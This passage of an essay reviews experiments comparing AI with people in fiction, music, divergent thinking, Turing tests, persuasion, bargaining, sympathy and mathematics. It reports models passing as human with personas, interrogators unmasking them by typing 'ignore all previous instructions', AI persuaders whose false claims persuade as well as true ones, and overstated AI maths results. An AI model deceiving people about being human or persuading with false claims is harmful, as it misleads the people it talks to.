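*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes. The writers earned $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of an acclaimed author, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same brief, which contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen. The 28 writers and 516 general readers with college degrees then compared the passages in pairs without knowing their source. The writers never judged their own work.

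The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o, training it further on chosen examples. They bought the complete works of 30 living authors as e-books, cut them into short passages, and had GPT-4o describe what happened in each. Then they trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn such descriptions back into the author's prose. The median cost was $81 per author.

| Readers | Chose prompted AI as better written | Chose fine-tuned AI as better written |
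|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | 57% | 70% |

The table's figures for prompted AI are converted from the paper's odds ratios, which make the preferences look stronger than they were. If readers choose the AI passage with probability p, the odds ratio is the odds for the AI passage, p/(1 − p), divided by the odds for the human passage, (1 − p)/p, which equals p²/(1 − p)². The trained writers' ratio for prompted AI was 0.13, which the paper describes as roughly an eight-fold preference for human writing. But 0.13 corresponds to a p of 0.27, so they chose the human passage a little less than three times as often as the AI passage.

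*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) seems to report the same experiment with different percentages. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI worked from a prompt, and AI writing in 62% after fine-tuning. Three experts judged each pair, and the percentages probably differ because a majority vote exaggerates a preference. If each of three independent judges has a 73.5% chance of choosing the human passage, the majority will choose it about 83% of the time, and a 58% preference for AI becomes 62% in the same way.

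Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict on both counts. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The experts disliked the prompted passages partly because they were dense with clichés, most of which fine-tuning removed. The blandness of a chatbot's default prose is therefore a poor guide to what the same model can write after more training.

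This result rests on a narrow comparison. Each fine-tuned model supplied only one passage, so the main test included just 30 machine passages. The human writers were imitating another author and following an outline they had not chosen, which takes a different skill from the one that wins literary prizes. General readers hardly agreed with one another about which passage was better, while the experts agreed fairly well, and more so after the models were fine-tuned. In interviews afterwards, some experts said they lost confidence in their own taste when they learned which passages they had preferred.

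The New York Times ran a much larger and looser test in March 2026, a quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and preferred the AI's 54% of the time. For each pair, the newspaper had Claude choose an existing piece of strong writing and then write its own version. The blog post *AI or Humans?* (2026) says that some of the human samples were not especially good. FlowingData (2026) points out that passages this short don't need sustained coherence, and expects that human writers would probably still have the advantage in longer ones.

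### Music

The most widely quoted figure about machine music is that 97% of people cannot tell it from human music. It comes from a survey that the polling firm Ipsos conducted in October 2025 for the French streaming company Deezer (2025). Deezer has a commercial interest in how streaming services handle AI music, and it used the survey in its press release to argue for clearly labeling such music.

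Ipsos played three clips to 9,000 people in eight countries. Two were AI-generated, according to TRT World's *Humans no longer able to distinguish AI-generated music from human-made tracks* (2025). TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) reports that all three were rock music and that the human-made clip came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

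Accounts differ on what listeners had to identify. The Independent reports that 97% failed to pick the human track, while Ross (2025), in *97% of people "can't tell the difference" between AI and human-made music*, writes that they had to say which tracks were fully AI-generated. Under either version, 97% is far more failures than guessing would produce. About 67% of people would fail if they picked one of the three tracks at random, and 87.5% would fail if they tossed a coin for each track.

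Either the scoring was strict, for example by counting "don't know" as a failure, or most listeners shared a wrong impression. Anyone who thought all three clips sounded human would have failed. That would still be impressive for the machine, but the finding would apply only to those three clips. The figure could easily have been 60% with different clips, and the large sample doesn't reduce this uncertainty, because all 9,000 people heard only those three.

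What people choose to listen to is better evidence of what they enjoy. The Jerusalem Post reports that the Velvet Sundown, an AI band, attracted about a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before the public learned how its songs were made. Curiosity about AI cannot explain why people listened before they knew it was involved, although publicity and recommendation software may have helped. The Yale Review mentions AI songs that have topped charts. Whether they fulfil the 2016 forecast of a top-40 hit depends on the chart, since a specialist one may require few sales.

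The supply of AI-generated music and books has grown faster than the evidence of demand for them. Deezer said in November 2025 that it was receiving about 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, 34% of the total. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that AI-generated books have become popular in self-publishing markets such as Amazon's Kindle store, and that companies such as Sudowrite help customers write whole books with AI. People steer and edit much of this work, so its sales don't show how well work made by a machine alone would sell.

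### Tests of divergent thinking

Psychologists also measure creativity with tests of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas in answer to an open question. In one quick test, the Divergent Association Task, the test-taker lists ten words that are as different from one another as possible. A program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that appear near it in a vast collection of text, and calculates the similarity of each of the 45 pairs. The score is 100 × (1 − the average similarity), so "rosemary" and "prickle" earn more than "shoes" and "soccer".

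*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models scored above the human average, but the top half of people scored higher on average than any model.

That comparison favors people, because the researchers chose the top half of people by their scores on the test itself but averaged all of a model's answers, good and bad. The best half of a model's lists would also beat that model's average. Comparing the model's average with all the human scores is more informative. On a setting that made its choices more random, GPT-4 averaged 85.6, higher than 72% of the human scores, so a little over a quarter of people did better than GPT-4 usually did.

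The human average varies between studies. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (2024) compared GPT-4 with people who averaged 76.95. Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, pooled results from 26,585 people, who averaged 80.86. A model scoring 79 would beat the first average but not the second.

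Zhuo and colleagues gave the task to 35 models, the largest more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest. On average, a tenfold increase in size added about 1.5 points, less than a quarter of the standard deviation of human scores, and the gains shrank as the models grew. They also found diminishing returns in film plot summaries. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that human haikus and film synopses ranged more widely in meaning than GPT-4's.

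These scores measure only variety. A program that drew ten nouns at random from a dictionary might do well on the word task, but its poems would not be worth reading. The task is a useful check on one part of creativity, but it doesn't test the ability to choose which unlikely combinations are worth keeping.

### What judges believe about the maker

The results of blind tests do not carry over to works labelled as human-made or AI-made. In their second experiment, Porter and Machery told one group of readers that a person had written the poems and another group that AI had. Nature Asia reports that those told AI had written the poems rated them lower on 13 of 14 qualities, whether the poems were actually by a person or AI. Chen and colleagues list similar results for paintings, music and news headlines. In the Deezer survey, according to The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025), 40%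 said they would skip AI songs altogether.

The effect persists without a label because people form their own suspicions. When Chen and colleagues reanalysed Alexander's test, they found that 76.6% of people believed a person had made their favourite picture, compared with 54.6% of everyone else who judged the same pictures. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, people were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. The link appeared for all 50 pictures and was about as strong for AI works as for human ones.

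In Porter and Machery's poetry experiment, too, the 230 readers were more likely to call a poem human if they had rated its quality higher, by 11.5 percentage points for each extra point on a seven-point scale. People may take their enjoyment of a work as a sign that a person made it, or they may enjoy it more because they already think a person made it. Chen and colleagues could not separate the two explanations with these data.

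If the second is even partly right, judges in a blind test mark down whatever looks machine-made to them, and their scores reflect suspicion as well as quality. This could explain some of the trained writers' dislike of prompted prose. The more confidently the detector Pangram classified a passage as AI, the less often they chose it. They may have disliked the clichés themselves, or disliked them as signs that a machine wrote the passage.

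The label may matter more than the quality in determining how soon people accept machine-made art in ordinary use, though it doesn't affect whether a machine can write a good poem. Price would matter too, as Chakrabarty and colleagues point out, since a reader who mildly prefers human authors might still buy a much cheaper machine-written book.

### How much of the work people did

A person chooses which of a machine's works the judges see. Alexander asked AI artists for their best pictures and threw out those with mangled hands or garbled text. He also avoided pictures with the familiar DALL·E look and human pictures with obvious giveaways. Huang and colleagues generated several versions of each painting and selected the one that best suited the comparison. These were sensible ways to make the tests difficult, but the scores reflect human selection as well as the machine's ability.

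Selection can have a large effect. If the quality of a machine's pictures follows a bell curve, the best of ten will on average lie about 1.5 standard deviations above the machine's mean, a level that only about one picture in sixteen reaches. A machine that is clearly worse than a painter on average could therefore match the painter's typical work once somebody had picked out its best pictures. Human artists discard failures too, and museums keep only a fraction of what survives, so the fair comparison is between works that have gone through equally severe selection. However, artists usually do some of the selecting themselves, whereas here the machine did none.

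The instructions given to the machine matter as much as selection. In the drawing experiment, artists led the unaided machine by 0.97 points on the combined creativity score. Including a person's idea in the machine's instructions cut that lead by nearly half, to 0.51. Even the "unaided" machine had help, because Rondini and colleagues had first fine-tuned it on the participants' drawings.

### Good works that resemble one another

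An experiment that shows each judge a few works cannot detect repetition across a model's outputs. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues were able to detect it because they ran each model hundreds of times. More than 90% of GPT-4-turbo's lists of ten unrelated words included "ocean". GPT-4, which scored higher, used "microscope" in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%. The most common word in people's lists, "car", appeared in 1.4% of them.

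Two word lists from GPT-4-turbo would both contain "ocean" more than 80% of the time, while two people's lists would both contain "car" about once in 5,000 pairs. Any one of the model's lists can look inventive, and a reader would have to see several to notice the repetition. More random settings reduced the repetition and raised GPT-4's score, so some of it comes from how people run the model.

Longer writing has the same problem. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which writers who relied on generative AI produced less varied work as a group, and the Czech poetry paper cites a study that found AI poems less diverse than human ones in structure, vocabulary and meaning. This hardly matters to a customer who wants one good story, but it is a serious problem for the claim that machines can replace artists in general, because a culture needs its artists to differ from one another.

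### Imitation, mastery and length

Most of these experiments test what Boden called exploration, the search for new works within an existing style. The poems imitated famous poets, the paintings old masters and the prose living novelists. The word task tests the first step of combination, since participants name unlike things but don't have to make anything from them. Rondini's drawing task tests combination more fully, and the machine did worst on it.

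Blind comparisons largely cannot measure transformation, in which an artist changes the rules of a style, because judges compare a new work with what they already understand and enjoy. Porter and Machery's readers preferred ChatGPT's plain verse to the harder work of poets who had changed how people write, so transformative work may well score worse in such tests. Evidence of transformation would take years to collect, because it consists largely of other artists taking up the new rules.

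These experiments also never had experts compare a machine's work with that of first-rate artists working in their own manner and on their own ideas. The poetry experiment and parts of Alexander's test used masterpieces, but most of the judges were not experts. When experts did judge quality, as in the fiction experiment, their colleagues had written the human passages to order.

The other gap is in long works. Chakrabarty and colleagues kept to 450 words partly because, in their view, language models could not yet sustain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without human help, though they thought this was "merely a matter of time". They tested models from 2024, which far more capable ones have since replaced, and research on art regularly lags behind the technology like this. Readers can judge from 450 words whether a writer can control a voice, but not whether the writer can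 plant a detail in the second chapter that takes on a new meaning in the thirtieth. The researchers of 2016 expected the bestselling novel to come twenty years after the hit song, and blind comparisons of short works can't test that prediction.

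## Experiments on conversation and persuasion

Someone who suspects that a conversation partner is a machine can ask another question, whereas judges of a poem or painting see only the finished work. Conversation is part of social interaction, which Moravec placed among the last abilities machines would master, and of social intelligence, which Frey and Osborne listed as a bottleneck to automation. Both terms cover several abilities, which machines might master at different times. Researchers have recently tested whether machines can pass as human, persuade people, bargain with them and comfort them. They have much less evidence on whether a machine can sustain a relationship.

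### Passing as human

In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges in a Turing test that it was human. It posed as a boy from Odessa who spoke poor English, which excused many of its mistakes. Frey and Osborne later dismissed it as "a good bullshit artist".

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) describes a harder test. An interrogator chats by text with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and has to say which is the person. The machine has to do more than seem plausible, because the interrogator can compare it with a real person. An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the person half the time.

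The participants were 126 students and 158 paid online workers, who played 1,023 games of up to five minutes. Some of the language models received only basic instructions, which said that they were in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others were also given the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. For comparison, the researchers included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They later repeated the test with different participants and fifteen-minute games.

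| Machine | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) first reported that interrogators mistook GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. If the machine had been indistinguishable from a person, they would have been wrong about half the time. The conversations did differ, but GPT-4.5 fitted people's idea of a human better than the humans did. Jones and Bergen suggest that the human participants might have done as well if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old.

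The interrogators mostly made small talk or asked about feelings and opinions, and only 12% of games included questions that tested knowledge or reasoning. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, perhaps because the models had learned from so much writing about subjects such as being in love. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or told their partners to ignore all previous instructions. They were also often right when they judged a partner to be human for not knowing something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test now measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is.

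The drop without the persona suggests a weakness in social reasoning. GPT-4.5 could play a convincing young person but did not do so without instructions, even though it had been told the aim of the game. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen likewise says that the models can appear human but may be less able to figure out what that takes.

A newer model may have been better at passing as human. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same description of the experiment as the human players and had it write its own instructions. They ran the test in Finnish, which they expected to be harder because models learn from much less Finnish than English. In an earlier experiment of this type, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who had grown up in Finland found it hard to pass as members of the majority. Yet 17 of the 36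 judges identified the human, 16 chose the machine and three were undecided. The sample is too small to show that the two were indistinguishable, since judges able to pick out the human 60% of the time might easily have produced the same result. The researchers also helped the model by telling it to match the length of the human's answers.

Many of the Finnish judges took slang and missing commas as signs of a person, but they were wrong more often than right when they relied on style. They did somewhat better when they looked for signs of a personal life, such as memories and feelings. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which the model got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers know what such talk should sound like, so a machine that can pass as human among strangers may still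 fail among people who share an activity.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on public policy. Each person then chatted, typically for about 14 minutes, with a human or an AI who argued for the position, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. To measure each persuader's effect, the researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among people who had chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

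The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

| Persuaders | Average shift in opinion, in points |
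|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The coaching lasted eight hours. Debaters could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

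The AI lost its lead over coached debaters when Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly human length and speed. Without those limits, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while a debater's averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The limits also reduced the AI's checkable claims from 37 to about 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and listeners could hardly tell them apart.

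Frey and Osborne expected persuasion to resist automation because it relies on common sense about people. In these conversations, it relied mainly on supplying a lot of information quickly, which computers have always been good at. Human persuaders who said they used stories, shared values or attentive listening did no better than those who used facts. But speed does not fully explain the AI's success, because even when slowed, it matched some of the world's best debaters after those debaters had trained against it.

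Hackenburg and colleagues then tested whether the AI could also persuade people to give money. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with people who had discussed something unrelated, those who had talked to the AI gave about 21p more on average, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more. The difference of nearly 15p between the AI and the canvassers is more certain than the three-to-one ratio, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than agreeing to a monthly donation.

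### Bargaining

A negotiator has to work out what the other side wants and how much it will accept. Machines already do some of this work. According to Frey and Osborne, Walmart was using AI to agree prices with some of its suppliers in 2023. In both exercises in *PieArena* (2026), students on a negotiation course reached a deal with AI agents in about 92% of sessions, but this is weak evidence of skill because anyone can get a deal by conceding enough.

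*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people with agents built on GPT-4o and with a statistical program designed for the bargaining game. The statistical program gained the most from its trades. The GPT-4o agents could do as well as people, though people tended to insist on fairness while the agents made concessions and looked for offers the other side would accept.

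That habit may matter little in a single game, but a supplier who deals with the same agent every month could learn to hold out for more. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and later models may bargain harder. The more lasting problem is that a weakness that would show up only in repeated dealings can be missed if we look only at a final score.

### Comfort

People who read or receive written sympathy often rate a machine's higher than a person's. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) had 556 people compare replies to descriptions of personal experiences. Participants rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of selected members of the public and of trained crisis responders. They still rated the AI's replies higher when the researchers revealed who or what had written each one.

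Doctors did no better in an earlier experiment that Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) describe in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. Medical professionals compared doctors' and AI's answers to 585 questions from an online forum, without knowing which were which. They preferred the AI's answer 78.6% of the time, and found the AI's answers both better and more empathetic. However, short forum posts don't show doctors' bedside manner at its best, and the judges were not the patients.

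Wenger and colleagues tested whether people would choose to hear from a human or an AI. In the first three experiments, participants imagined themselves in a situation, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died in his sleep. They then picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth, they sought replies about their own experiences. Participants chose humans more often, yet they rated the AI's replies as better, more effective at making them feel heard, and the product of more effort.

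The ratings have a weakness, because participants rated only the replies they had chosen. Anyone who never picked the AI deck never rated an AI reply, so the people most averse to AI had the least influence on its scores. The choices are stronger evidence than the ratings. In the first experiment, five student research assistants had written the human replies in advance. Participants still preferred to hear from them, even though they could not expect a relationship or even a second message.

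### Ability and preference

These choices could mean that machines lack an ability or that people prefer other people. Wenger and colleagues describe an experiment that separates these explanations. Participants wrote about a difficult situation in their lives, and each received a reply written by a person or by AI and labelled as one or the other, regardless of its true source. The AI's replies made people feel more heard than the human replies did, which is evidence of ability. But the same replies did worse when labelled as AI. Since the words did not change, that difference must reflect a preference about the source, as with the labels on poems and paintings.

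The preference seems to be weaker for arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. This may be because people can judge an argument without caring who made it, whereas sympathy matters partly because somebody cares. If so, better wording from a machine will never fully satisfy a person who wants sympathy from someone who feels it. Jefferson's objection to machine-written sonnets was likewise to the maker rather than the work. The objection to machine sympathy may keep people employed as counsellors for a long time, but it does not show that counselling is hard for a machine in the sense that Moravec's landscape was meant to measure.

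Frey and Osborne support their case for personal presence with two examples. They say some doctors are much better than others at getting patients to take life-saving medicines, and suggest that trust built through personal relationships helps. They also cite venture capitalists, who relied more on partners they already knew when the pandemic stopped them from meeting in person. The second example suggests that people learn things face to face that they miss on a screen. Neither example compares a person in the room with a machine, so both leave open whether a machine with a good voice and a camera could pick up the same signals.

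### What text leaves out

Every experiment with a human opponent also limited that person to text, without face or voice. The canvassers had to type, though most had not learned to raise money that way. Speech would probably narrow the AI's lead in persuasion, because a 294-word message takes about two minutes to say aloud, while a debater could say 54 words in about 20 seconds instead of taking a minute and a half to type them. Other advantages of presence may be smaller than Frey and Osborne suppose. Hackenburg and colleagues cite studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and in which attentive listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. But these studies used video, so they don't show how much meeting in person would help.

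Moravec placed social interaction on a peak because he thought evolution had made people very good at it. People were reading faces and tones of voice, and keeping track of who was friendly with whom, long before they began to write. Text chat therefore leaves out much of what his argument was about. It is also the kind of social contact for which language models have the most examples to learn from. Success in text chat shows that machines can handle much of what people say to one another, which Moravec might not have expected so soon, but a machine that succeeds at it could still misread a facial expression or a silence.

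The experiments also omit long relationships. The Finnish games lasted up to 100 minutes, but judges asked only about five questions on average. The persuaders in Hackenburg's experiments were strangers to the people they talked to, whereas a doctor or a friend can draw on years of trust. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. About four and a half months after the fundraising conversations, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain or strengthen the effect. Frey and Osborne forecast that long relationships would stay with people, which a single conversation between strangers cannot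 test.

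## Test records in games, language, programming, mathematics and research

Machine results in games, examinations and open mathematical problems are easy to date because each win, pass or proof happens on a particular day. Long relationships are harder to assess because they leave few records that anyone can score. AI Impacts kept a list of datable results up to January 2024, and most later ones have been reported in the news. The criteria used to date them vary a good deal.

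| Task | Date | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1997 | Deep Blue beat the world champion in a match |
| *Jeopardy!*, a television quiz | 2011 | IBM's Watson beat two of the show's most successful players |
| Go | 2016–17 | AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and then Ke Jie, the top-ranked player |
| Speech transcription | 2016–22 | Microsoft claimed to match professionals on recorded phone calls (2016), and OpenAI's Whisper came close to them (2022) |
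| Translation | 2018, disputed | Raters scored Microsoft's translations of Chinese news level with professionals' |
| School essays | 2023 | Teachers rated ChatGPT's essays above students' |
| Programming | 2023–25 | GPT-4 solved two-thirds of a set of short exercises (2023), and an OpenAI system solved every problem in a world final (2025) |
| Competition mathematics | 2025 | Two systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad |
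| Research mathematics | 2026 | Specialists or proof-checking software confirmed proofs of famous open problems |

The essay result comes from *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold et al., 2023), in which teachers rated ChatGPT's essays against ones that school students had posted on an online forum. Essay writing would have no date if the machine had to beat the best in the world, as it did in chess and Go.

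The translation result depends on how much text the raters saw. Microsoft's raters judged single sentences. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Läubli, Sennrich and Volk showed professional translators whole articles, and the translators preferred the human versions. Raters who see one sentence at a time can't notice when a program translates the same name in two different ways.

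A program can beat the best human players and still have a serious weakness. In 2022, five years after Ke Jie's defeat, researchers used machine learning to find strategies that people can use to beat the best Go programs. These programs could defeat any professional in an ordinary game but could still lose to a trick that a human amateur would see through.

The spacing in the table is surprising, though the order is much less so. School essays and research mathematics are about three years apart, but the median forecasts in the 2016 survey put them 43 years apart.

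### Programming

The short exercises that GPT-4 attempted in 2023 each required a few lines of Python. In September 2025 an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems at the world final of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best student team solved 11. Contest problems are hard but short and fully specified, whereas most working programmers spend their time changing large programs that other people wrote.

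SWE-bench Verified was meant to test coding ability with 500 real problems from open-source projects. A model solves a problem if its changes pass the project's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that the company audited 138 problems that models often failed, and at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. The leading models had also seen some of the benchmark's problems in training, a fault known as contamination.

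The flawed tests covered at least 82 of the 500 problems, so a flawless programmer could lose up to a sixth of the marks unless their solutions happened to match what the tests required. Because contamination raises scores and flawed tests lower them, a difference between two models near the top of the scale may not reflect any difference in skill.

### From contests to open problems

The International Mathematical Olympiad sets six problems for the world's strongest school pupils. In January 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from past Olympiads. That July the company's systems reached the silver-medal standard on a full paper, but people had first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some. A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of that year's six problems, working in ordinary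 language and within the contest's time limits.

The 2016 respondents expected machines to take 35 years to master the Putnam, an undergraduate mathematics contest. About nine years later, in November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human entrant scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year by then, so the model's training data may have included them, but that can't explain the Olympiad results.

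Contest problems have short solutions that the setters already know. Epoch AI, a research organisation, wrote the Tier 4 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark to be closer to research. When it launched the tier in July 2025, the best system scored about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

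The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. The errors account for little of the rise from 5%, since a perfect solver would have scored 50% even if half of the original problems had been impossible to answer correctly.

Testing machines on open problems avoids leaked or incorrect answer keys, but someone has to know that the problems are still unsolved. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found existing papers containing the solutions. On the website that listed the problems, "open" meant only that its owner, Thomas Bloom, did not know of a solution.

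Seven months later, in May 2026, a language model resolved a fairly well-known open problem for the first time, Erdős's unit distance conjecture, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. In September OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

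### The October manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, produced by a model that the public could not use. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

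OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and, if the claims are right, fully solved about 234 of them, or 6%. No mathematician has solved open problems at close to that rate, but readers who see only the successes could easily think the model usually succeeds. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

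About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step, and the rest depended on human readers to check them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error in one undermined two others that relied on it. The company also revised 14 others.

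Specialists need time to work through so much material. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 of the manuscripts. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Sutherland expects that most of the results are right or fixable but that some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

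The best-checked major result, and one of the most important, concerns the Riemann Hypothesis. The hypothesis states that every zero of the Riemann zeta function, apart from a well-understood family, has a real part of exactly 1/2. These zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that none of them has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry also rules out anything below 1/8. Mathematicians call this a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, and nobody had previously excluded a strip of any fixed width. Leech and colleagues note that the proof has a Lean version, which someone outside OpenAI has rechecked. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have unpacked the argument.

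It is less certain how much help the model had. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from one prompt to one AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Sutherland advises treating such claims as unverified until outsiders can use the model and replicate the results. OpenAI says the zeta result did not come from its standard procedure.

### A proof that few people can read

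On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the full Riemann Hypothesis. He posted a four-page note and 17 million lines of Lean code.

Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement it claims to prove. Somebody still has to make sure that this is the statement mathematicians care about. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers needed about a day to confirm four things:

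1. The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, the shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had vetted it.
2. The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same file.
3. The code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

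These checks go well beyond what most published proofs receive. They matter because Lean code and its accompanying paper can differ. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge and his team found that OpenAI's Lean code for Navier–Stokes does not match the proof in its paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports. Hansen thinks the code probably does solve the problem. If so, the theorem is true, but the paper gives a different argument from the one in the code. Nobody outside a small committee can check OpenAI's later claim about another Millennium problem, Yang–Mills theory, because the company has kept the 1,147-page proof private.

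The Riemann proof is strong evidence of what a specialist and a machine can do together, but weaker evidence of what a machine can do alone. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that Alpöge is not yet expert in those parts of the argument. People may have been close to a proof without AI. Months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians his own 900-page draft, which they are still working through.

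Forecasters did not expect this. Understanding AI reports that superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050.

The 2016 survey's mathematical task was to find and prove theorems fit for top journals. Machines can now evidently prove such theorems, but it is harder to judge whether they can find them, because OpenAI has not explained where all its problems came from. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some of the problems were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that the model had probably posed them itself.

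Journals also expect a paper that people can follow. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the October manuscripts as AI slop, and a colleague of the mathematician Melissa Lee could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. A strict judge could still say that machines have not mastered the task, but a more lenient one would count it as mastered, which lowers the concordance of the 2016 survey.

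### Puzzles chosen because machines failed them

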